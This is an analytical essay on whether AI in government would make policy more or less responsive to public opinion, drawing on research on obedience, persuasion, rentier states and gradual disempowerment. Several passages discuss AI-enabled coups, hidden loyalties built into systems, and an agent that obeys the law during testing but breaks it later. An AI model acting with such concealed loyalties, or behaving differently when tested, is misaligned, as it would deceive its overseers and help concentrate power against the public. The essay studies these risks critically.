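Somebody would still have to use judgement, because the software needs a rule for what counts as missing an appointment. Whoever writes that rule decides for the whole country at once, and probably works close to the minister or for the company that supplies the software.

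### When more obedience helps

A simple equation shows what is at stake:

Match with the public = (Obedience × Match of orders) + ((1 − Obedience) × Match of staff decisions)

Obedience is the share of cases in which the order settles the outcome. In the rest, staff decide for themselves. Suppose a government's orders match majority opinion 55% of the time, and replacing staff with AI raises obedience from 70% to 95%. (These numbers are invented, though 55% is also the figure that Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki found for Congress.)

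| How often staff decisions match the public | Total match at 70% obedience | Total match at 95% obedience |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 58% | 55.5% |
| 45% | 52% | 54.5% |

In the first row, the total before AI is (0.7 × 55) + (0.3 × 65) = 58. More obedience moves the total toward 55%, the figure for the orders. The public loses if staff were following its wishes better than ministers were, and gains if staff were following them worse. Either way, the change is only 2.5 points, because staff decided a minority of cases and differed from ministers by ten points.

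The effect can be much larger if staff choose which orders to resist. Suppose a government gives 100 orders, of which the public favours 55 and opposes 45. Staff block 30 of them, including 25 that the public opposes. Fifty popular orders take effect and 25 unpopular ones don't, so the public gets what it wants on 75 of the 100 orders. An AI that blocked only five orders, four of them unpopular, would reduce this to 58.

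Now suppose that 25 of the 30 orders the staff block are popular. The public then gets what it wants only 35 times. An AI that instead blocked four popular orders and one unpopular one would raise this to 52.

Officials' own choices have sometimes protected the public and sometimes harmed it. Soldiers have refused to fire on peaceful crowds, and registrars in the American South used their discretion over literacy tests to turn away Black voters. Research on responsiveness mostly stops at the adoption of a policy, so it doesn't estimate how often staff decisions match public opinion. Without that estimate, we can't be confident that obedient AI would help or harm the public.

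### How obedient AI could enlarge the gap

The equation counts every order equally, but an order to cancel an election matters more than a thousand orders about parking. Human refusal may be most valuable for rare orders like the first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. A leader whose AI systems could do their work might no longer need their consent. Davidson and his co-authors think that heads of state, military officials and the heads of leading AI projects are most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. The dangers include AI that is openly loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties built into a system, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

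Obedience can also protect an elected government. A traditional military coup begins when officers disobey, and a rebel general couldn't recruit an army of AI systems that took orders only from the elected government. But the same army would make it easier for that government to stay in power after losing an election. That kind of coup would be harder to reverse than a traditional one if no human soldiers were left to change sides.

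Losing human judgement could also matter at the lower levels of government. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) describe a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. A human warden would face a lawsuit for violating the prisoner's constitutional rights, and the state would probably pay the damages. If the warden were an AI, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a person under the relevant law, the state may be immune, and the medical staff were deceived.

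A legislature could fix this particular problem by letting prisoners sue the state. Immunity and indemnity rules already shield many human officials, so they may have little fear of being sued. But officials, unlike an AI, can go to prison for serious abuses. Unless designers build respect for the law into an AI, its main reason to obey the law would be to keep its superiors out of trouble.

Strict obedience to the law can produce results that hardly anyone wants. Most drivers sometimes roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police usually ignore it. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the company had to recall it because the habit is illegal. Bullock and colleagues worry about "perfect enforcement" of rules that legislators wrote expecting some leniency. They also see a possible benefit, since fully enforcing a bad law may push legislators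 to repeal it. But Congress often fails to pass popular changes, so people could live under the bad law for years first.

AI could also help officials pursue goals they already have. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, congressional offices gave better meetings to visitors when an email described them as donors. An office with AI could check the donation history of everyone who writes in, which no human assistant has time to do. It could also search a long bill for clauses that would please a donor without attracting voters' attention. Nobody has shown that offices do this, but it requires no new motive, since AI would only reduce the work involved.

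Bullock and colleagues think centralized control may be the most important danger. If a few people can direct a whole bureaucracy without persuading anyone below them, their views count for more, and every mistake they make affects everyone.

### How it could shrink the gap

The same cheap labour could also help people whom governments now serve badly. When staff are scarce, officials have to choose which cases get attention, and richer people often benefit. In Shanghai, for instance, officials dealt with complaints from richer apartment complexes faster. If an AI could handle every complaint the same day, officials would not have to put some people's complaints ahead of others'.

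American tax audits show how bad automation can widen the income gap and better automation might narrow it. The Internal Revenue Service uses simple rule-based software to start audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The software can check their returns easily, which helps explain why the service audits them so often and why it audits Black single mothers disproportionately. Bullock and colleagues expect more capable AI to recognize harmless discrepancies and work through the complicated returns of the rich. Such AI would remove a technical excuse for auditing the poor more heavily, but the service would still have to decide to audit the rich.

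AI could also help government agencies carry out a legislature's decisions more faithfully. Economists call it a "principal-agent problem" when someone acting for another has different aims or information. If elected legislators pass a popular pollution limit and an agency friendly to the industry neglects to enforce it, more obedience to the legislature brings policy closer to what the public wants (second row of the table).

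Better information about opinion might also help shrink the gap, since politicians in several countries misjudge what their voters want. An AI could estimate local opinion on each amendment shortly before a vote. In Butler and Nickerson's New Mexico experiment, receiving such figures at that stage changed how some legislators voted.

AI might also make legislators less dependent on lobbyists for expertise. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafting and political advice that small offices can't afford. Business groups can pay for more of this help than renters or low-paid workers can. With AI, a legislator who cares about renters could get a competent draft of a housing bill in an afternoon. But lobbyists would have AI too, and nobody has tested whether cheaper expertise would reduce their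 influence. Legislative offices would also rely on AI companies, which have their own interests.

These benefits come mostly in routine work, where governments already mean to serve people but lack the time or knowledge to do it well. The worst dangers arise when a government means to act against people. A country could therefore get faster benefit payments and fairer audits for years, and not notice until a crisis that it had lost a safeguard.

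### Changing the public instead of the policy

A government can also close the policy gap by changing what people want. If support for an unpopular law rises from 45% to 55%, congruence improves even though the government has done nothing that people originally asked for. Governments have always tried to persuade people, and there is nothing wrong with arguing openly for a policy. But AI could make persuasion so easy and effective that public agreement with the government would be weak evidence of whether it serves the public.

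*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI is. In the main studies, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance, and could win cash prizes.

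| Persuader | Average shift toward the position argued, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI systems won largely because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. An AI that had to write at human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

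When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These people had agreed to a political conversation, and participants in most such studies are paid to have one. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found in survey experiments that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. These results may not hold when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

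In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this shifted support for a specific proposal by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on a broader measure was small but probably real. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which shifted support for the proposal by 21 points.

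Four in ten people in the stealth group received no arguments about basic income, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. The rarity of arguments wasn't the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is much less persuasive than a long discussion. Participants in the stealth group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

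Both studies found that AI can change minds once a real political discussion begins, but neither shows how many people will have one. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in a sample from one week in September 2026, 5.75% of American conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, touched on politics, policy or social issues. Only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

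A rough calculation shows the difficulty for a government. Suppose it wants to raise support for a law from 45% to 50%, and each open conversation raises support by 21 points among the people who have one. About 24% of the public would need to have that conversation, because 0.24 × 21 is about 5 points. If the effect fades as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the government would have to hold these conversations shortly before a vote or keep repeating them.

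Velez and colleagues argue that a company which pushed harder would lose users to its rivals. People can't go elsewhere for government services, so an official chatbot that handled taxes, benefits and school places could raise political subjects more often with less risk of losing users. A government that controls what every chatbot in the country may write has even less reason to worry about people switching. But people may trust an official chatbot less when it praises the government, and neither study tested an official chatbot.

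Hackenburg and colleagues also note that cheap persuasion could help charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer opponents. Whether it does depends partly on the companies that build the models, because they can decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

### Whom current rules tell AI to obey

AI developers and legal scholars have proposed several limits on obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents in government to refuse illegal orders, just as a loyal employee may refuse to commit a crime. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their superiors without regard for the law. They don't recommend a general ban on government AI, partly because it could improve public services and governments may need it to supervise other AI. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that governments should verify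 that an agent obeys the law before giving it official power.

Verifying that an AI follows the law may be the hardest part. *The Law-Following AI Framework* raises the possibility that an agent will obey the law during testing and break it later. Even an honest agent would need a way to judge whether an order is legal when the government's own lawyers have approved it and no court has ruled on it.

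Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is meant to guide its behaviour, goes beyond existing law. Illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed many people's cooperation, and Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if Anthropic itself asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining or using power by fair methods, whether elections, courts or a free press can check that power, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic also warns that laws may change in ways that make dangerous concentrations of power easier, so Claude's support for checks and balances shouldn't depend on the law requiring them.

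Four invented orders show how these approaches differ.

| Order from the government | Fully obedient AI | Law-following AI | AI that follows Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out a lawful tax cut that most voters oppose | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| Withhold a prisoner's medicine as punishment | Obeys | Refuses | Refuses |
| Postpone a required election indefinitely, as most voters want | Obeys | Refuses | Refuses |
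| Spy on government critics under a new law that allows it | Obeys | Obeys, if the law is constitutional | Refuses |

Only the tax cut is an example of the policy gap as political scientists usually measure it, and neither set of limits would change it. In the election case, both sets would go against the majority. The limits are meant to preserve people's ability to remove a government and to live safely under it. That matters a great deal, but it wouldn't bring ordinary policy closer to public opinion.

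Replacing many officials with copies of one model also changes the chance that someone refuses an illegal order. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of 50 officials, each with a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. If 50 copies of an AI all make the same decision, the chance is still 10%. The difference is smaller in practice because officials influence one another and one refusal may not stop the order. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would be a stronger check than any group of officials, but that check would depend on how one company trained the model and on whether a government could replace it with another.

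OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the businesses and individuals who use its models. By late 2025 it also included commitments not to let the models be used for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life. These commitments resemble Anthropic's limits, but they mostly cover how people may use the models.

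China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard directs companies to test their models on questions the models should refuse, and to achieve a refusal rate of at least 95%. Although the rules don't require an AI to carry out every official order, they restrict what citizens can learn and discuss with it, which may bring public opinion closer to policy without any change in policy.

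### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using its products in their defence work. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the California Law Review's website, notes that the constitution didn't govern the military version of Claude. The dispute was therefore more about what a contract would allow than about whether Claude would refuse an order.

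The Pentagon argued that a private supplier should not decide how the military operates. The law already limits what the armed forces may do, and commanders answer to an elected president, while nobody elected Anthropic. OpenAI, which made its own agreement with the Pentagon, took a similar view. Sam Altman told its staff that they might approve of one strike and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt.

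Anthropic argued that current AI isn't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. It also argued that surveillance law doesn't yet account for AI. The government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. "All lawful purposes" could therefore permit surveillance that legislators never considered.

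The Pentagon generally has a better claim to decide than Anthropic, because voters can at least replace the president. But voters who elect a president don't necessarily want AI to watch them, and in practice the executive's own lawyers often decide what counts as lawful until a court disagrees. Congress could settle the matter by writing both of Anthropic's restrictions into law or rejecting them. Until it does, a company's refusal protects the public only while the company and its competitors keep refusing.

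## Would governments still respond to people whose work and taxes they no longer need?

Governments would probably keep responding to people whose work and taxes they no longer need for as long as contested elections decided who governs, but no country has yet tested this. Today's governments depend on their people for taxes, labour and soldiers as well as votes. If AI supplied the money, labour and military force, only votes and the law would still make governments answer to the public. Evidence from oil states, local taxes and mass armies suggests that dependence on people for more than votes does matter, though less consistently than the most worried writers assume.

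An obedient AI carries out whatever a government decides, and a government that no longer needs people's work and taxes might have less reason to decide in their favour.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI rebelled and nobody staged a coup. Their argument has six claims:

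1. Economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" with people, meaning that they broadly produce what people want.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
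4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that AI has made rich can spend its money on changing the law, and the new law can make it richer.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could end up unable to influence what happens to them, or even to get what they need to live.

For states, the second claim rests largely on taxes and force. A government that depends on taxing its people has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and in work. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and it can't badly mistreat the population it recruits them from. AI could supply both the revenue and the force.

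Kulveit and his co-authors think that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would then depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them. A government that ruins a rebellious region today loses that region's taxes, but it would save money by ruining a region that lived on government payments.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar worry the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with varied economies. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing its people's work, earns little from building schools. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on AI revenue to face the same incentive. This could threaten even the jobs that are often called safe because people will always want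 a human to do them. Most parents would probably want human teachers, for example, but a government with no use for educated workers has less reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than oil's, since AI doesn't run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers.

### Whom does a ruler need?

Selectorate theory gives a more general account of why rulers look after some people and neglect others. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. It might be a few hundred generals and officials in a dictatorship and about half the voters in a democracy.

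Suppose the leader of a country of one million people has $1 billion to spend. Spending it on hospitals would be worth $3,000 to each person. The leader could instead hand it to the winning coalition:

Payment to each supporter = Budget ÷ Size of the winning coalition

If the coalition has 1,000 members, each can receive $1 million, and a leader who builds hospitals instead will soon face a rival. If it has 500,000 members, each can receive only $2,000. Even the leader's own supporters then prefer the hospitals, so a leader who is no kinder than the first still serves the public better.

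The book's theoretical argument is stronger than its statistical evidence. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone re-examined the statistics in 2008 and found that much of the apparent effect of coalition size disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy.

If a dictator could replace most of his officers and officials with AI, he would need a smaller coalition to stay in power. A prime minister would still need as large a coalition as before, because election rules fix how many votes a party needs, and an unemployed person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's. Selectorate theory therefore gives no reason to expect a democracy to neglect jobless voters while elections still decide who governs. But the theory also implies that leaders would prefer to depend on fewer people, and AI could help them do so.

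Wealthy people might not object if governments stopped responding to people they no longer need. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that European elites accepted democracy and welfare states partly to prevent strikes and riots, and partly because their factories needed healthy, educated workers. AI and robots could remove both reasons, making elites less dependent on workers than feudal lords, who needed peasants to grow their food. In one of Carvalho's examples, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. The family used to pay tax on its profits, wage bill and shopping, but now there are almost no transactions to tax. The government loses this revenue just as mass unemployment raises the demand for benefits, and has to bargain with the AI companies over what it can still afford.

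Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. He makes the argument in words rather than with a mathematical model, so we can't use it to estimate how much automation would be enough. Carvalho also gives little weight to how cheap it might become to support everyone. If AI made a country ten times richer, keeping everyone at today's standard of living would take about a tenth of its income, and an elite might pay that to avoid trouble. But people who depended on that support would have little protection if the elite changed its mind.

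According to research reviewed in *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), rulers first shared power because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers, and because growing equality made the rich less afraid of what poor voters might take from them. Democracies then lasted partly because they tended to grow faster, win more wars and handle information better than dictatorships. Von Knebel thinks automation could weaken all of these advantages. For instance, a dictator with AI might be able to handle the volume of economic information that was too much for Soviet planners.

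Carvalho treats fear of revolt as a major reason for reform. Von Knebel doubts that it was the main one, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are no more likely to be democracies. That is weak evidence, since strikers and crowds can frighten a government without guns. The disagreement affects when governments might stop responding to their people, because surveillance could make revolt hopeless long before robots replaced most workers. Carvalho cites research finding that Chinese local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems help suppress it.

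### How much do governments still need workers?

Kulveit and his co-authors wrote that labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60% "for over a century". In the third quarter of 2026, labour's share was 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). By another measure, it was 49.6% in the same quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The three figures are based on different definitions, so the difference between 60% and 52.7% doesn't mean that labour's share fell by seven points.

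| Figure | What counts as labour income | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% | Pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | GDP of the whole economy |
| 52.7% | Pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of businesses outside farming |
| 49.6% | Employees' pay and benefits only | Gross domestic income, the total income from producing GDP |

The 52.7% figure leaves out government, farms and households, as Mullin (2019) explains in *Three Measures of Labor's Share*. The 60% figure comes from FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, which covers only 1950 to 2023, so it can't show a century of stability either.

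A fair comparison uses a single series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labour's share stayed at about 62% from 1950 to 2001 and then fell, according to the Bureau's own analysis (2016). The analysis attributed between a third and a half of the fall up to that time to the way the Bureau estimates self-employed people's pay. The Tax Foundation has made a similar complaint about the current figures. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share was already mostly between 54% and 57% after 2010, so most of the decline came before AI could do much office work. Labour's share also includes chief executives' salaries, which makes it a poor measure of how ordinary workers are doing.

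Governments depend on workers even more than these figures suggest, because they tax work heavily. Taxes on corporate profits supplied only about 12% of government revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD's members are mostly rich democracies) in 2022. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. To show what would happen as wages shrank, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work could raise:

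Maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = L ÷ (1 + e × L)

L is labour's share of income, and e measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If e is 0.5, an illustrative value, the maximum revenue is 46% of GDP when labour's share is 60%, 18% when it is 20%, and just under 5% when it is 5%. Raising that 18% would mean taking about nine tenths of everyone's pay, so a government would look for other revenue long before then. But at today's labour share, rich democracies are far from being rentier states.

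### Does oil make governments less democratic?

Oil states are the closest examples of governments that don't need their people's taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. He suggested three reasons. Oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, and it pays for police and soldiers. It can also make a country rich without the education and skilled jobs that usually help people to organize.

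Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. An oil state may be a dictatorship for reasons that predate its oil, such as a weak government that never learned to collect taxes. They therefore followed countries over time, using data from as early as 1800, and checked whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. In general, countries did not, and in some of their results greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

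Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that looking at such a long time span hid a change in oil's effect. Foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil until governments in many producing countries took over the industry in the 1970s. Oil seemed to protect dictators only once the money went to the state. This is plausible, and it fits the theory better than a curse that works at all times. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence, and many of the oil states in that period were neighbours with much else in common.

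Norway shows that a democracy can find oil and stay democratic. It had honest officials, working courts and a free press before it found oil in 1969. It now owns a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and aims to withdraw only what the fund is expected to earn. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries they studied became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Still, Norwegians kept working and paying high taxes, and oil supplies only about 30% of the state's revenue, so Norway's example doesn't show that good institutions can survive without taxpayers.

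Oil states without democracy differ widely in how well they provide for their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, 109 of every 1,000 babies were still dying in 2010. (Irwin and his co-authors are therefore wrong to list Oman among states where most people live in abject poverty.) Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they had faced a serious threat of revolt and wanted to prevent another.

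So a government can look after people whose taxes it doesn't need if it fears them. That is somewhat reassuring if AI only makes governments less dependent on people's taxes, but much less so if AI also makes revolt harder. Oil states also still need people as soldiers and officials, so AI's effect may be larger than their experience suggests.

### Do taxpayers get better government?

Comparisons between countries will probably never settle the argument about oil. Local governments offer cleaner tests of the narrower idea that officials behave better when their revenue comes from the people they serve.

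In 2013, Laura Paler published an experiment with more than 1,800 people in Blora, a district of Java in Indonesia. She randomly varied whether an awareness campaign led people to think of the district's budget as coming from their taxes or from a windfall. People who thought of it as their tax money were more willing to monitor the budget and take political action against the officials in charge. Their tax bills hadn't changed, so the effect came from how they saw the money.

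Luis Martínez studied how local governments in Colombia used two kinds of income. Property tax revenue rose when the authorities updated the official values of land and buildings, while oil royalties rose and fell with the world price. Extra tax revenue improved services such as schooling and clean water much more than the same amount of royalties did. A 2017 study by Lucie Gadenne found a similar pattern in Brazil. When municipalities joined a programme that helped them collect more of their own taxes, they built more and better school facilities. Extra grants from the federal government had no such effect.

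Mayors choose whether to join a tax programme, and those who do may already be more competent. Gadenne reduced this problem by using differences in when municipalities joined, but couldn't eliminate it. Still, two studies of different taxes in different countries have consistent results, and Paler's experiment suggests a reason. This evidence is better than any we have on oil and democracy, but it concerns how well local governments spend money, not whether national governments keep holding elections.

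Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a percentage added to the price of AI output when a customer buys it. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which AI companies usually charge.) They want it passed while governments still have a reason to help people who are out of work. The tax could replace lost revenue, but it wouldn't make a government need its people's labour again. If Paler's result holds elsewhere, people who see the tax on their own bills might at least keep watching how the government spends it. If companies paid it out of sight, people might treat it like oil money.

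### What did mass armies win?

Governments that needed millions of soldiers often gave something in return. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tracked taxes in 20 countries over two centuries and found that countries raised taxes on the rich mainly when they fought wars with mass armies. In the United States, the top income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

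Countries that mobilized large armies raised their top tax rates much more than countries that didn't. Taxes would have risen anyway because war is expensive, but Scheve and Stasavage think the difference came from an argument about fairness. If the state conscripted poor men to fight, the argument went, it should also conscript rich men's wealth. People therefore gained from military service partly because generals needed them and partly because serving gave them a claim that others accepted.

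In earlier work on inheritance taxes, Scheve and Stasavage found little sign that extending the vote had raised taxes on the rich. In the Brazilian and American studies, however, new voters brought higher spending on health and other services. Votes may therefore win people services without winning them a large share of rich people's wealth. People without jobs would need such a share in an economy where most income went to the owners of AI.

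Of the ways governments depend on their people, the need for mass armies is the only one that many democracies have already lost. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and now fights with far fewer soldiers. Its top income tax rate fell from 70% to 28% by 1988, though for many reasons besides the end of the draft. The people the army no longer needed kept the vote. Democracy survived the loss of this support, but the government still needed people's work and taxes.

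### Can votes outlast economic leverage?

Pensioners are the clearest example today of people whose work a government doesn't need. They pay less tax than workers and cost much more, yet few politicians dare to cut their benefits. Carvalho notes that old-age poverty in the United States fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and cites research that attributes the whole improvement to Social Security, the public pension system. Carvalho also thinks ending the system would be politically impossible, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people lose protection once the economy no longer needs them.

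Pensioners show that votes can protect a large group with little economic leverage of its own, but they have two advantages that people who had never had a job would lack. They worked for decades and feel they have earned their pensions, which gives them a claim like the soldiers' claim on the rich. Their children are also workers who would otherwise have to support them.

A sceptic can reply that the vote itself depends on economic leverage. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes parties, courts and civil society as a "protective belt" around democracy, and argues that they drew their strength from industrial conditions. Unions, for example, could stop production because factories needed their members. If a strike by every worker reduced output only slightly, a government would have less to fear from ignoring a court or postponing an election.

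However, the forces that sustain an institution may differ from those that created it. Judges enforce laws, and officials obey judges, partly because they expect everyone else to do the same. Such expectations can last long after the original reasons for the institution have gone, but they can also collapse quickly. In research that von Knebel cites, only about a fifth of democracies that had begun to turn authoritarian avoided a breakdown. Nobody knows whether votes and courts could keep governments responsive without economic leverage behind them, and it would be unwise to test this by letting AI take over the army and the civil service.

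### Would anyone keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve most citizens, but argues that some people would still hold power. Even if nobody earned a wage, the income from AI would go to its human owners. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. With honest AI advisers to warn them, the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China would have strong reasons, and the means, to avoid giving away their power. The post estimates that a world where everyone loses control, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

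Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that competition forces people into choices none of them want. A president who kept humans in charge of the army might lose a war to one who didn't. But the post's argument is stronger, because two governments and a handful of companies can make agreements much more easily than millions of people can, and the paper says little about how such a small group would lose control.

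For the governed, though, it hardly matters whether a few dozen people keep control or nobody does. An AI that faithfully served those few dozen would still ignore what everyone else wanted. The objection gives a reason to think human extinction is less likely, but it barely weakens the claim about governments and their citizens.

The post also suggests waiting, since a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That would be sensible if their ability to respond stayed the same, but if the argument is right, they would lose the power to fix the problem as they came to understand it.

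### Was the starting point healthy?

One critic, writing in 2026, accepts most of this reasoning but rejects Kulveit and his co-authors' initial assumption that institutions are fairly well aligned with people before AI arrives. The critic cites Gilens and Page as evidence that American government already serves a minority, and concludes that the decline began long ago and AI will only speed it up.

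Gilens and Page's result is too uncertain to rely on that heavily, because Enns's reanalysis left it unclear how much influence average citizens have. The result is also about influence, whereas the claim that institutions are "fairly aligned" is about whether people get what they want. Gilens and Page accepted that people often do.

The critic has a stronger point in asking what "fairly" means, since Congress follows the majority on polled issues only a little more often than chance. Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that polls miss much of what governments do without controversy, such as keeping the water clean. Their argument needs only some existing alignment for AI to erode, and there is good evidence that some exists. But "fairly" is too vague to show how much people could lose, which would take a more precise estimate of that alignment.

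If Gilens and Page were right after all, the argument about AI would become more worrying, because government would serve everyone else only where their interests matched those of the affluent. Many of those interests match today, partly because most affluent people also live on their salaries. A household at the 90th income percentile could lose its jobs to AI too, and would then have more in common with the poor than with the people who owned the AI. Those owners would be the very rich, and researchers have never been able to measure how much the very rich influence policy.

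## Is public opinion the right standard?

Public opinion is only part of the right standard for policy. A government that spends years going against what most people want, without explaining why, is failing them. But majorities can be misinformed, they can oppress minorities, and they don't include people who can neither vote nor answer a poll. A government should therefore explain any gap between its policy and public opinion, and sometimes it will have a good reason for the gap.

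Political scientists who measure responsiveness often treat it as a test of how democratic a country is. Andrew Sabl found in *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory* (2015) that almost all political philosophers reject that test. If the philosophers are right, an AI that followed public opinion perfectly could still be badly directed.

### Do people have opinions to follow?

In 1964 Philip Converse gave the best-known reason for doubt. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, and 10 in 20 would have done so by tossing a coin. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and made up an answer on the spot, while others had firm opinions that never changed. If s is the share with firm opinions and everyone else picks a side at random, then:

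Share who take the same side twice = s + (1 − s) ÷ 2

Thirteen in 20 is 65%, which makes s 30%. On this model, seven people in ten were guessing.

People's answers are still unstable. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice in the same survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer within minutes, and clearer wording barely reduced this. But Jenke and King don't think this shows a lack of preferences. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote in four races. Choosing A every time was the best strategy, yet about 45% switched between the candidates. If people answer partly at random even when they know which option is better, a changed answer is weak evidence that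 they have no view.

Averaging removes much of this randomness. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) found that people's views look stable when researchers combine many questions on the same subject. Averaging across people helps too. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro, 1988) examined 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans more than once, and found no significant change in the overall result on 58% of them. Of 173 questions asked often enough to check, only 18% showed opinion swinging back and forth within a few years. When opinion did move, it usually moved for an understandable reason. In recessions, for instance, fewer people wanted to spend on space programmes.

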